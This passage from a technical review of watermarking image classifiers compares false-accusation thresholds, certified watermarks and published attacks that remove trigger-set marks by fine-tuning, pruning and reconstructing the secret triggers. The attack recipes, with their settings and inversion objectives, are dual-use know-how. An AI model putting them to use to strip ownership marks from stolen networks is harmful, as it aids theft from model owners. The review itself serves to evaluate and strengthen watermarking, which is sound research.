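(*DeepMarks* scores a correlation, so the coin-toss calculation does not apply. For Content, Noise, Frontier Stitching and BlackMarks the threshold varies with the scheme's settings, and the table gives the largest.)

Uchida's scheme behaves as theory predicts. BlackMarks also stores bits, but some of its trigger images produce the expected bits on unmarked models too, so on ImageNet an owner needs about 81 correct bits out of 100 before the result counts as evidence of a mark. Frontier Stitching has the same problem on ImageNet. Under Le Merrer and colleagues' rule that 59 correct answers out of 100 prove a mark, more than one in twenty unmarked models would be wrongly identified as marked. Lukas and colleagues point out that a competitor can innocently raise this score by training a network to resist adversarial examples, a common precaution.

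In Jia's scheme on ImageNet, the trigger images are pictures of tiger sharks with a small square added, and the target label is "hammerhead". A network without the watermark presumably sometimes labels tiger sharks as hammerheads, which would explain why the threshold is so far above chance.

### When the matches are not independent

Random labels prevent this problem because they give every unmarked model the same chance of a match, however strongly it favors some classes. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026) relies on this when it applies Adi's method to classifiers that store one long vector per class and choose the class whose vector is most similar to the input's.

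The owner can then calculate the threshold from the exact binomial distribution, without fitting a curve. With 50 trigger images and ten classes, requiring 11 matches keeps the chance of a false accusation below 1 per cent (0.935 per cent), and requiring 14 keeps it below 0.1 per cent (0.029 per cent). In 36,000 trials on MNIST with keys unrelated to the models, Poursiami and colleagues observed rates of 0.925 and 0.014 per cent.

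When Choi and colleagues fed ten million random inputs to a CIFAR-10 network, it put 99.62 per cent of them in one class and never used five of the ten classes. They object that a normal curve fitted to 30 unmarked models ignores such biases toward certain classes, which differ from one network to the next, and propose measuring them in the suspect model itself.

In their method, the owner first feeds the network millions of random inputs and records how often it predicts each class. A class that never came up still has some small probability, so the owner then keeps going until one of the missing classes appears. For a CIFAR-100 network with 49 missing classes, this took another 11.5 million inputs on average, which puts the combined probability of the missing classes at about 9 in 100 million. From these probabilities and the trigger labels, which come from the owner's digital signature,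 the owner works out how many matches to expect by chance.

Choi and colleagues conclude that on CIFAR-10, 14 matches out of 100 are enough to keep the chance of a false match below one in ten million. This threshold is far too low, because their calculation sets the expected number of matches at exactly ten, as if each class appeared ten times in the signature. A signature's digits are effectively random, so the class a network predicts most often may well appear 14 times or more, and a network that almost always predicts that class will then reach the threshold. This happens for about 12 per cent of signatures. With random labels, it takes 29 matches to keep the chance below one in ten million.

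Noise lacks the protection of random labels because all its trigger images share one target label. An unmarked model tends to match either most of them or hardly any, so the hundred images are closer to one independent test than to a hundred.

Suppose that one unmarked model in ten matches every image and the other nine match none. The mean is still 10, but the standard deviation is 30 instead of the 3 expected for independent matches. A normal curve with these values gives a threshold of 0.59, which 5 per cent of unmarked models should exceed. But 10 per cent exceed it, and raising the threshold would not help because those models score 1.00. If the mean were 10, the measured threshold of 0.4867 for Noise on CIFAR-10 would correspond to a standard deviation of about 23.5, nearly eight times the figure for independent matches.

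The same flaw undermines some statistical calculations. *DeepTracer* supports its 20 per cent threshold with a binomial formula for 2,000 verification images, each with a one in ten chance of getting the target label. If the images were independent, 400 matches would lie 15 standard deviations above the mean, and the risk of an unmarked model reaching the threshold by chance would be negligible. But the images share a target label and are all built in the same way from four classes, so an unmarked model that misclassifies one of them is likely to misclassify many. Adding more such images therefore lowers the calculated risk but does little to strengthen the evidence.

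### How many unmarked models are enough

When the threshold cannot be derived from theory, the owner has to test unmarked models, and 20 or 30 are too few to measure rare errors well. As a rule of thumb, an event that never happens in n independent trials could still have a true rate as high as 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. An owner who tests 30 unmarked models and accuses none of them can therefore rule out only false-accusation rates above about 10 per cent, or above about 15 per cent with 20 models.

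Reading 100 keys from each model does not solve this. It gives 3,000 scores, but if they depend mainly on how each network tends to behave, they provide little more evidence than 30 scores would. For every scheme except those that mark weights or activations, Lukas and colleagues used ready-made public networks as the 20 ImageNet models. These networks have many designs, including VGG19 and MobileNetV2. The variety is useful because a competitor might use any design, but it leaves only one or two examples of each.

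An owner would need to test about 3,000 unmarked models without wrongly flagging any to show that the false accusation rate is below one in 1,000. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), which covers marks in pictures, sound and video, uses a slightly stricter convention and gives a figure of 3,688 independent sources. Lukas and colleagues put the cost of training one ImageNet network at $43 in rented computing time, so training 3,000 would cost about $129,000. A large company could afford that, but it would be a lot for an academic group with eleven schemes to test.

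Fitting a curve avoids that work by extrapolating to the part of the distribution that nobody has observed. Choi and colleagues report that the method fails at very small error rates. It often gave no threshold for Noise and Content on CIFAR-10, or for any of the four older schemes tested on CIFAR-100. Noise had a mean of 10 matches and a standard deviation of 23.5, so an error rate of one in 100,000 would require 110 matches out of 100, which may explain why the method can fail to give a threshold.

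Some newer schemes test more models. *THEMIS* (2025), a scheme for networks that run on users' own devices, sets its threshold at 40 per cent after comparing 100 watermarked models with 100 clean ones. The clean models all scored well below that, which would put the false-accusation rate under about 3 per cent. That estimate is a little optimistic, because *THEMIS* used the same models to choose the threshold and to justify it.

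*CREDIT* (2026) derives a decision threshold with proven limits on both false alarms and missed copies. It applies the threshold to an estimate of mutual information, a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. The guarantee covers any independently trained model, and both limits shrink exponentially as the owner adds verification inputs.

### Putting the schemes on one scale

Because the thresholds differ so much, raw watermark accuracies are not comparable between schemes. A score of 0.5 is overwhelming evidence for Adi's scheme on CIFAR-10, barely enough for Noise, and worthless for BlackMarks. Lukas and colleagues therefore rescale each raw score x using the scheme's threshold θ:

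S(x; θ) = max(0, [(1 − θ′) / (1 − θ)] · x + (θ′ − θ) / (1 − θ)), with θ′ = 0.5

The formula moves every threshold to 0.5 and leaves a perfect score at 1. For a raw score of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 it gives:

- Adi (θ = 0.1504): (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3496) / 0.8496 ≈ 0.71
- Noise (θ = 0.4867): (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.0133) / 0.5133 ≈ 0.51

Both marks count as retained, Adi's by a wide margin and Noise's by a narrow one. The result for BlackMarks on ImageNet is negative, so the formula sets it to 0.

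Rescaled scores below 0.5 can be misleading. If an attack removes Adi's mark so completely that no labels match, the rescaled score is still 0.41 on CIFAR-10 and 0.497 on ImageNet. On a chart, the ImageNet score makes the mark look as if it only just failed. For schemes with low thresholds, the rescaled score shows little more than whether the mark passed or failed.

### How high to set the bar

A stricter threshold protects honest competitors and helps thieves. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) takes the strict side. Its scheme, NeuralMark, hides 256 bits in the weights and demands that 88.28 per cent of them, or 226, be correct. By the formula

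P ≤ (1/2ⁿ) Σᵢ C(n, i), for i from 0 to n − 226, with n = 256

the chance that a forged key passes is less than 1 in 2¹²⁸. Such extreme odds make sense if the opponent is a dishonest claimant of the kind that Liu and colleagues describe, who can try many forgeries in private. The price is that a thief escapes by spoiling 31 bits. With a threshold at p = 0.05, the thief would have to spoil 115.

Lee and colleagues found it hard to say what share of the trigger labels a network should have to keep to prove ownership, so they counted the results at several thresholds. Their simplest test was fine-tuning by an attacker who does not know the scheme. When a mark counted as surviving if the network kept at least 10 per cent of its trigger labels, the attack removed the marks from 19 of the 55 networks. When the threshold was 80 per cent, it removed them from 36. The other 17 networks fell between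 the two thresholds, so whether their marks survived depends on which one is used.

In three of the 36 cases, the watermark had failed before the attack began. Lee and colleagues could not embed Jia's watermark firmly on every dataset, and the source models returned only 15.54 per cent of the trigger labels on CIFAR-10, 60.94 per cent on TinyImageNet and 62.76 per cent on CIFAR-100. All three cases count as successful removals by fine-tuning at the 80 per cent level.

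Other marks in the group were badly damaged but still useful to their owner. After fine-tuning, Adi's scheme kept 51 per cent of its labels on MNIST and 60 per cent on CIFAR-10. With 100 random labels and ten classes, an unmarked model would match 51 labels less than once in 10²⁴ attempts, so either result would be strong evidence of theft. The CIFAR-10 network would also be well above the threshold of 0.1504 that Lukas and colleagues measured for that dataset.

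## Removing trigger-set marks by fine-tuning and pruning

A thief who holds the network file would probably try fine-tuning first, since it takes only some ordinary pictures and a little extra training. The thief's training loss includes no trigger images, so gradient descent soon corrects changes to the weights that make the network worse on ordinary pictures, but nothing corrects changes that spoil its response to a trigger image. The network can therefore gradually stop giving the planted labels.

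Fine-tuning can remove a mark through catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task tends to lose an older one. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) treat the trigger set as the old task and the attacker's pictures as the new one. The network keeps its ordinary task because the attacker's pictures resemble those the owner trained on, while the trigger images have odd content, odd labels or both. But if the network already labels the attacker's pictures correctly and confidently, it has almost no loss to reduce, so its weights hardly change and the mark stays.

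### Four ways to fine-tune

Adi and colleagues defined four variants of the attack. They differ in which layers the attacker trains and in whether the attacker first overwrites the last layer with random numbers. Lukas and colleagues used the same four, with these labels:

| Variant | Layers that change | Last layer at the start | Labels for the attacker's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune last layer | Last only | As stolen | True labels |
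| Fine-tune all layers | All | As stolen | True labels |
| Retrain last layer | Last only | Random | The source model's answers |
| Retrain all layers | All | Random | The source model's answers |

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score for class i is pᵢ − qᵢ, where p is the network's probability and q is the probability given as the label. If the attacker uses the stolen network's own probabilities as labels, p equals q, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't change the network. Setting the last layer to random weights makes p and q differ, so training can start.

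Training only the last layer is a mild attack because the earlier layers still produce the same outputs for a trigger image. Training all layers is harsher because the randomly initialized last layer causes large errors at first, which disturb the earlier layers.

Adi and colleagues gave their attacker as many training images and epochs (passes through the data) as the owner had used. They also planted a second trigger set in networks that already had one. Fine-tuning removed most of the second set but did not damage the original.

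### Which trigger sets survived

Lee and colleagues' results were much worse for the owner. Their non-adaptive attacker, who doesn't know the scheme, trained each stolen network for ten epochs at a fixed learning rate chosen after exploratory runs. The table gives the percentage of trigger labels kept under each of eight of the eleven schemes. An asterisk marks an attack that reduced accuracy by more than the five-point limit.

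| Scheme | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 99.3 | 100 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 92.8 |
| Noise | 5.9 | 84.5 | 99.1 | 0.4 | 93.8 |
| Jia | 99.8 | 27.3 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 40.9 |
| Adi | 51.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 100 | 26.0* |
| Frontier Stitching | 35.0 | 79.0 | 24.0 | 66.0 | 13.0* |
| Content | 57.0 | 0.4 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 13.2* |
| Mark | 40.3 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
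| DeepSigns | 11.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Unrelated kept over 92 per cent of its trigger set on all five datasets, while Mark and the trigger-set version of *DeepSigns* failed on all of them. Most other schemes did well on one dataset and badly on another. Noise kept almost its whole trigger set on CIFAR-10 and almost none of it on TinyImageNet, so a test on CIFAR-10 alone would have made it look as strong as Unrelated.

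Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. One is distance from the decision boundary, the border in the space of images where the network's output class changes. Fine-tuning shifts these borders slightly, so a trigger image deep inside its planted class should be more likely to stay there than one near the edge. To measure the distance, they altered trigger images step by step until the CIFAR-10 networks classified them differently. Noise and Unrelated images needed larger alterations than *DeepSigns* and Mark images. This supports the explanation, but they used only one image collection and chose these four schemes because they were the most and least robust. Whether distance would also rank the schemes in the middle is unknown. The results for Frontier Stitching are consistent with the explanation, since it deliberately places its trigger images near the boundary and lost many of them.

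The other explanation is that Noise and Unrelated each give all their trigger images the same label. The network can then learn one general rule instead of a hundred exceptions, which should be harder to remove. But a shared label can't be enough by itself, because Content also uses a single label and did badly on every collection. Lee and colleagues write that the other schemes use different labels for each image, which isn't true of Content.

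Ngo and colleagues tested the effect of labels more directly by embedding the same kinds of trigger image once with a fixed label and once with several. The fixed-label marks were more robust in most cases. The difference was clear on a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, but hard to see on ResNet-18. A fixed label therefore probably helps, but only modestly. It also makes matches on unmarked models much harder to interpret.

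### Training harder

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and it matters at least as much as the choice of layers. Gan, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* that many schemes are reputed to resist fine-tuning because they were tested at small learning rates. When they fine-tuned networks marked with one such scheme, ROSE, the mark's success rate was 97.5 per cent after training at a learning rate of 0.00001, 77.5 per cent at 0.001, 42.5 per cent at 0.01 and 10 per cent at 0.02.

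Their standard attack on CIFAR-10 fine-tunes the network for thirty epochs on a fifth of the original training images, starting with a learning rate of 0.05 and halving it every five epochs. The high initial rate moves the weights far from their starting values, and the lower rates then let the network converge. Against an ordinary watermark of the Unrelated type, this cut the trigger responses from 100 to 18.8 per cent, while test accuracy fell only from 93.5 to 91.5 per cent.

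That type of mark looked almost indestructible in the tests by Lee and colleagues. The two attacks differ in more than the learning rate. Lee and colleagues used a different optimizer, which makes the rates hard to compare, and their attacker added extra pictures labelled by the source model, which can preserve a network's old behaviour. In a later, adaptive attack on the GTSRB network marked with Unrelated, the mark survived when the attacker included these pictures and fell to zero when the attacker left them out. I therefore read the 92 per cent as resistance to one particular attack.

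Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues reach a similar effect by another route. Their attack, from *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), has two phases. The attacker first trains with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and lets the test accuracy drop. Then the attacker switches the penalty off and fine-tunes until the accuracy recovers. With learning rate η and decay λ, each step changes a weight w to

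w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η ∂E/∂w

where E is the ordinary loss. The first term shrinks every weight. The second restores the weights that ordinary pictures need, but does nothing for weights that serve only the trigger set. Lukas and colleagues used a decay of 0.1, a hundred times the value in normal training, for five epochs on CIFAR-10. If the learning rate were 0.01 and the batch size 128, a weight that no ordinary picture depends on would shrink to about half its size. At the normal decay it would lose less than 1 per cent.

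Lukas and colleagues ran this attack on the seven schemes that train a trigger set into the network. It removed every mark except Noise and Unrelated on CIFAR-10, but only Adi's on ImageNet.

REFIT, a removal method from 2021, protects the task instead of attacking the mark. Lee and colleagues report that it improves fine-tuning by means of elastic weight consolidation, a technique that researchers developed against catastrophic forgetting. It adds a penalty to the loss:

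(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i in the stolen network, and Fᵢ measures how strongly the network's outputs on ordinary pictures depend on that weight. Important weights stay near their old values while the rest can change freely, so the attacker can train harder before accuracy drops. Lee and colleagues recommend that future testers use such newer attacks, but they did not run REFIT themselves, so their counts may overstate how robust the schemes are.

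### Pruning

Lukas and colleagues pruned weights at random until a chosen share of each layer's weights, between 10 and 95 per cent, were zero. Lee and colleagues removed the smallest weights, because these contribute least to the sums in each layer. They tried six levels from 5 to 80 per cent and kept the result that damaged the watermark most while lowering accuracy by less than five points.

Only 7 of the 55 networks reproduced fewer than 80 per cent of their trigger labels after the attack, and that count overstates the attack's effect because three of the seven are again the networks in which Jia's mark had already failed. On CIFAR-10, trigger accuracy for that mark rose slightly, from 15.5 to 17.8 per cent. The largest drop was for *DeepSigns* on MNIST, from 100 to 39 per cent.

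This was a mild test, however, because Lee and colleagues pruned only fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer. A standard ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 has one such layer, with 640 of the network's roughly 850,000 weights. We can infer little from this result about what would happen if a thief also pruned the convolutional layers.

Fine-pruning is a more direct attack on the mark. The attacker runs ordinary pictures through the network, removes the units that are rarely active, assuming that they serve the backdoor, and then fine-tunes the network to restore its accuracy. Gan and colleagues removed the least active 90 per cent of units in the last layer before the fully connected ones, then applied their standard fine-tuning. Pruning did not help the attacker on CIFAR-10, where a Content mark kept 74.6 per cent of its responses, compared with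 56.8 per cent after fine-tuning alone. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, pruning reduced the figure for the same type of mark to 9.3 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent after fine-tuning alone.

### Restoring a faded mark

A network that fails the ownership test may still contain the mark. Ngo and colleagues found that further training on the owner's original pictures, without any trigger images, can make the mark detectable again.

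They marked two networks for CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, using five embedding methods that included Adi's and Jia's. Each trigger set had 200 images. The attack was 50 epochs of fine-tuning on pictures the network had not seen. The owner then trained the network for 30 epochs on the original training pictures alone. How much came back depended on the trigger images and on the attacker's learning rate:

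| Trigger images | After an attack at 0.0001 | After an attack at 0.0005 or 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with added noise | Mark returned, in some cases to 100 per cent | No clear trend, especially on the transformer |
| Adversarial examples | Mark returned | Sometimes returned after 0.0005 |
| House numbers (unrelated) | Mark returned | Rose on ResNet-18, but swung between high and low values |
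| Pictures with overlaid text | Little recovery, and sometimes a further fall | Little recovery, and sometimes a further fall |

Ngo and colleagues explain this with basins of attraction, which are regions of weight values from which training leads towards the same minimum of the loss. The original training left the network's weights near a minimum that fits both the task and the trigger set. A mild attack moves the weights away from this minimum but keeps them in its basin, so training on the original pictures moves them back towards it, where the trigger responses still work. A strong attack moves them out of the basin, and the same training no longer brings them back. The explanation also fits the finding that retraining did not restore the mark in any copy made by model extraction, since the weights of those copies were never in that basin.

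If a mark returns in this way, the attack had made it unreadable without erasing it. The usual tests don't distinguish hidden marks from erased ones, because they measure watermark accuracy only once, straight after the attack. The difference doesn't matter in practice to an owner who can only send queries. Ngo and colleagues suggest that it could matter in a court case, where a neutral expert might retrain the suspect network, or with a hosting service that lets customers fine-tune its models.

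Before a court could rely on this evidence, unmarked models would need to be retrained as a control to see whether their trigger accuracy also rises. Ngo and colleagues argue that only a previously marked network gains trigger accuracy from retraining, but they describe no such experiment. The swings are also a concern, because an owner who checks after each of 30 epochs and reports the best score has 30 chances of a false match. If each check had a 1 per cent risk and the checks were independent, the total risk would be 26 per cent.

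The same idea can protect a mark while a licensed customer adapts the network. Ngo and colleagues fine-tuned on one batch of original pictures after every two batches of new ones. On ResNet-18, this slowed the loss of marks based on noise and unrelated triggers, and it helped Jia's scheme most. On the transformer it did not help, and in some cases the mark faded faster.

### A guarantee within a fixed distance

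Tests against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, therefore set out to prove that removing a mark requires changing the weights by at least a certain amount. An earlier method could calculate the smallest change that removes a mark, but it had been applied only to a network with 150 hidden units.

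Let θ be the network's weights and f(θ) its trigger accuracy. It is very hard to determine how far f can fall when θ changes a little, so Bansal and colleagues prove a limit for a smoothed version of f instead. To compute the smoothed version, the owner makes many copies of the network, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of each copy, and takes the median of the copies' trigger accuracies.

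1. Choose a distance ε and calculate p = Φ(−ε/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For ε = σ, p is 15.9 per cent.
2. Find the score s that all but a share p of the noisy copies reach. Suppose 84.1 per cent of them score at least 70 per cent.
3. Let the attacker move the weights by any δ shorter than ε. This moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The share of copies below s grows fastest if all the bad weight settings lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
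4. Even then the share grows only to Φ(−ε/σ + ‖δ‖/σ), which is less than Φ(0), or one half.
5. Fewer than half the copies now score below s, so the median is still at least s, here 70 per cent.

The guaranteed distance is thus a multiple of σ, and its cost rises steeply. The owner has to estimate a rare event from a sample, and this takes at least the following number of noisy copies for 95 per cent confidence:

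| Guaranteed distance | Share of copies allowed below s | Noisy copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 15.9% | 18 |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 131 |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 2,218 |
| 5σ | 0.00003% | About 10 million |

The owner raises the smoothed score by training the network on trigger images while adding noise to its weights. Bansal and colleagues average the gradient over 100 draws of noise and raise the noise level σ from 0 to 1 within each epoch. Training with noise lowers test accuracy, so they start it only after five epochs of normal training. They consider the resulting certified distance substantial compared with the range worth certifying.

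Fine-tuning can move the weights further than the guarantee covers. Gan and colleagues found that only 40 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 moved a ResNet-18's weights by 0.14 times the length of the whole weight vector. With σ = 1, a guarantee of 3 covers that move only if the weight vector is shorter than about 21, and the full attack runs for thirty epochs. The learning rate again matters a lot. A plain gradient step moves the weights by at most rL, where r is the learning rate and L the largest gradient, so leaving the guaranteed region of radius ε takes at least ε/(rL) steps. That minimum is 500 times higher at a rate of 0.0001 than at 0.05. According to Gan and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues tested fine-tuning only at 0.001 and 0.0001.

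The guarantee also doesn't cover checks made only by querying the suspect network, because the owner needs the network's weights to add noise to them. A thief may also be able to defeat the noisy check without changing the network's answers. Many image networks rescale the activations after each convolutional layer, so dividing that layer's weights by ten has almost no effect on the output. Noise of a fixed size is then ten times larger relative to the weights and can make the mark undetectable, unless the owner first scales the weights back.

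The guarantee does not cover model extraction, because the copy's weights need not be close to the owner's. If the copy has a different architecture, the distance between the two sets of weights isn't defined. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not resist extraction.

Bansal's guarantee covers changes to the weights up to a certain Euclidean length. Shifting each of d weights by a small amount c produces a change of length c√d, so in a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, a guarantee of 3 allows a shift of only 0.0009 in every weight at once. Ngo and colleagues describe an extension by Ren and colleagues (2023) that uses ℓₚ distances with large p, which depend mainly on the largest change to any single weight. It certifies marks with another form of smoothing, based on functions called mollifiers, and aims for a guarantee that does not shrink as networks grow. Like Bansal's,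 this guarantee covers only changes to the owner's weights, so it does not apply to extraction.

### Mark-free networks close to the marked one

Gan and colleagues moved a marked network's weights in the direction that most damages its trigger responses. The mark fell close to zero within a relative distance of 0.03, about a fifth of the distance that fine-tuning covered, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed high. A thief can't calculate this direction without the trigger images, but the result shows that accurate networks without the mark lie very near the marked one, where a cruder attack may find them.

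Their remedy is to find such neighbours during training and repair them. At each step the owner calculates the damaging direction, moves the weights along it by 2 per cent of their length, and measures the trigger loss there. Gradient descent then adjusts the original weights to lower this loss together with the ordinary one:

minimise over θ: L(θ, ordinary) + α · max L(θ + δ, trigger), with ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.02 ‖θ‖

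The method failed in its plain form because the networks used batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over the current batch of pictures. A batch of trigger images has unusual averages, so the owner was defending the mark under conditions that an attacker with ordinary pictures never creates. When Gan and colleagues took the averages from ordinary pictures instead, the average loss of trigger responses over six attacks fell from 63 percentage points to 10.

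The table shows the percentage of trigger responses left after their standard fine-tuning. The results in the middle column are for the noisy training of Bansal and colleagues, but with the mark checked by ordinary queries. Every attack in the table lowered accuracy by less than five points.

| Images and trigger type | Ordinary embedding | Bansal and colleagues | Gan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
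| CIFAR-10, Content | 56.8 | 27.0 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Noise | 28.4 | 0.1 | 66.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Unrelated | 18.8 | 9.5 | 96.2 |
| ImageNet subset, Content | 22.2 | 6.4 | 57.6 |
| ImageNet subset, Noise | 9.5 | 15.4 | 33.8 |
| ImageNet subset, Unrelated | 47.4 | 38.9 | 94.0 |

In five of the six rows, training for a certificate left a weaker mark than ordinary embedding did. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover changes this large or checks without noise. But Bansal and colleagues found that their marks also resist removal better in practice, and these results conflict with that finding, most likely because the learning rate was much higher.

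Gan's own method did far better, and lowered test accuracy by less than half a point on CIFAR-10 and by one to three points on the ImageNet subset. Ngo and colleagues later compared it with four other methods at lower learning rates and found that none was consistently best across trigger types and labels. Gan and colleagues concede that their defence assumes an attacker who changes the weights only a little. A real thief can change them by any amount that preserves the model's accuracy.

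## Attacks that reconstruct the secret trigger images

A thief who had the trigger images could remove the watermark by training the stolen network to give them other labels. The owner keeps the images secret, but the network has learned to respond to them, so its weights hold some information about what they look like. With white-box access, the thief can search for images that produce the same responses and train the network to relabel those instead. The copies needn't be exact, because networks generalise, and relabelling a rough copy may also change the response to the real image.

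The attacker adjusts an image's pixels until the network returns a chosen label, as when making an adversarial example. This works on every network, watermarked or not, so most of the images that produce the label are unrelated to the watermark. The attacks differ mainly in how they guide the search towards the real triggers.

### Searching for one small pattern

Neural Cleanse, a backdoor defence from 2019, assumes that the trigger is a small pattern that sends any picture to one class. For each class t, it looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ that minimise

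Σₓ loss(f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ), t) + λ |m|

The mask's value at each pixel, between 0 and 1, sets how far the pattern replaces the picture x there. The second term penalises large masks. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern is probably a planted shortcut. The attacker can then fine-tune the network on pictures that carry the pattern but have other labels, or prune the units that respond to it most. Neural Laundering, a version designed for watermarks, reuses the search and then prunes the weights that the pattern activates, in several rounds.

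Lukas and colleagues included both attacks in their tests and found that no attack from the literature removed all eleven marks. One reason is that few trigger sets fit the attacks' assumption. Content fits it because it puts the same small overlay on every trigger image. The pattern in Noise covers the whole picture, so the penalty on large masks makes it harder to find. Adi's abstract images and the Unrelated pictures contain no added pattern.

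*MIRA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested Neural Laundering on ten marked CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 labelled pictures. The attack removed only the Content mark. Four others (Unrelated, Frontier Stitching, Exp and Mark) kept more than 90 per cent of their trigger labels, and the remaining five kept between 43 and 76 per cent. Adi's mark, for example, kept about 48 of its 100 random labels, when the decision threshold was just over 14. An attack has to destroy nearly all the responses to get below such a threshold, so a reconstruction that captures only some of them isn't enough.

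Lu and colleagues also tested the search in Neural Cleanse separately. They told it which labels the owner had used, then unlearned the patterns it found. The Content mark fell to 6 per cent, but Jia's kept 97 per cent and Adi's 88 per cent. The patterns looked meaningless and much alike, and Lu and colleagues conclude that they were general adversarial patterns for CIFAR-10. Jia's result is more surprising than Adi's because Jia's trigger images carry a small added square. However, these images are entangled with ordinary pictures, so there may be no separate shortcut to find.

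### An autoencoder for each class

An attacker who knows the scheme can look for the right kind of image from the start. Lee and colleagues build this knowledge into an autoencoder, a network that takes in an image and produces a new version of it. They train it to minimise

L(x, t) = L_ae(x, x′) + λ · L_f(t, f(x′))

Here x is an image the attacker supplies, x′ is the autoencoder's output and f is the stolen network. The first term keeps x′ similar to the scheme's trigger images, and the second makes f label x′ as t. Against Adi's scheme, the attacker feeds the autoencoder abstract images from the internet and uses the mean squared difference between x and x′ as the first term. The outputs are then abstract images that f labels as t.

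The attacker doesn't know which labels the owner planted, so they run the procedure once for every class and pool the results. Each run takes 3 to 12 minutes, so ten classes take at most two hours and a hundred classes take 5 to 20 hours.

The attacker then fine-tunes the stolen network as before, but adds the generated images, each with a random label other than t. The table gives the percentage of trigger labels left after this attack. An asterisk marks an accuracy loss above five points.

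| Scheme | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 32.8 | 99.8 | 17.3 | 15.8 | 0.0* |
| Noise | 0.4 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 10.2* |
| Jia | 97.4 | 33.6 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 23.2* |
| Adi | 45.0 | 83.0 | 54.0 | 100 | 23.0* |
| Frontier Stitching | 14.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Content | 39.7 | 54.0 | 26.9 | 0.0 | 75.2* |
| Mark | 19.8 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 1.5* |
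| DeepSigns | 11.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The two schemes that had best withstood plain fine-tuning were weakened most. On CIFAR-10, Noise fell to 3.78 per cent, compared with 99.14 per cent after plain fine-tuning, and Unrelated fell to 17.26 per cent, compared with 99.10 per cent. Unrelated on GTSRB was the exception, because the attacker's extra pictures protected it.

Across all schemes, the adaptive attack removed 39 of the 55 marks at the 80 per cent threshold, only three more than plain fine-tuning. It succeeded on six networks where plain fine-tuning had failed, five marked with Noise or Unrelated and one with Frontier Stitching. But it failed on three where plain fine-tuning had succeeded, in two cases because test accuracy fell too far.

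In some cases the mark survived the adaptive attack much better than the plain one. The Content mark on GTSRB kept 53.96 per cent of its labels instead of 0.36, and Adi's mark kept 83 per cent instead of 51. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoders, which imitated random noise well but were poor at imitating the more intricate overlay in Content. Poor imitations would explain why the adaptive attack did no better than plain fine-tuning, but it is less clear why they would make it do worse. Training on the random labels may change the weights in ways that have little to do with the mark, leaving less of the training to remove it. A cautious tester should run both versions and report the result of the more damaging one.

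The generated images also help in model extraction. The attacker adds them, with the same random labels, to the images that train the new network. On CIFAR-10, the copy then returned only 9 per cent of the Unrelated scheme's trigger labels, instead of 95 per cent, but the GTSRB copy still returned all of them. At the 80 per cent threshold, each of the eleven schemes failed on at least one dataset. At the 10 per cent threshold the gain was again small, as the attack destroyed 18 watermarks instead of 16.

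For pruning, the attacker compares the activations for x and x′ and removes the parameters where they differ most. This damaged five networks that had withstood ordinary pruning. On MNIST, for instance, Unrelated fell to 17 per cent. It was still the weakest of the three adaptive attacks, and several of the largest drops came with too much loss of accuracy. Like ordinary pruning, it changed only the fully connected layers.

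### Neural Dehydration

Lee's attacker has to know the watermarking scheme, but an attack by Lu and colleagues removes that requirement. They first called it MIRA ("model inversion-based removal attack") and published a revised version, *Neural Dehydration*, at the computer security conference CCS in 2024. It exploits the fact that most owners, to make a mark robust, show the network the trigger images far more often than ordinary ones, for example by putting some in every training batch. A hundred trigger images can then leave a strong trace in a network trained on 50,000 images.

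**Recovery.** The attacker starts with 250 random images for each class c and adjusts their pixels to minimise

loss(f(x̂), c) + α₁ ‖x̂‖² + α₂ TV(x̂) + α₃ Σₗ (‖μₗ(B) − μₗ‖² + ‖σₗ²(B) − σₗ²‖²)

The first term pushes the images towards the label c. The next two discourage extreme pixel values and sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels. The last term steers the search towards the watermark. Batch normalisation layers store the average μₗ and variance σₗ² of their activations during training, and the trigger images contributed to both. The attacker makes the batch B reproduce these stored values in every such layer except the last two, because matching those would pull the images towards the average of all classes.

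The attacker deliberately matches the stored values, which describe all classes together, with images of one class at a time, because the aim isn't to produce realistic pictures. DeepInversion, a general-purpose method, recovers images of mixed classes. For the target class of Jia's scheme, it produced more lifelike frogs than Neural Dehydration did, but unlearning them left about 98 per cent of the trigger responses in place. Unlearning the cruder images from Neural Dehydration, many of which had white patches like the real trigger, removed the watermark.

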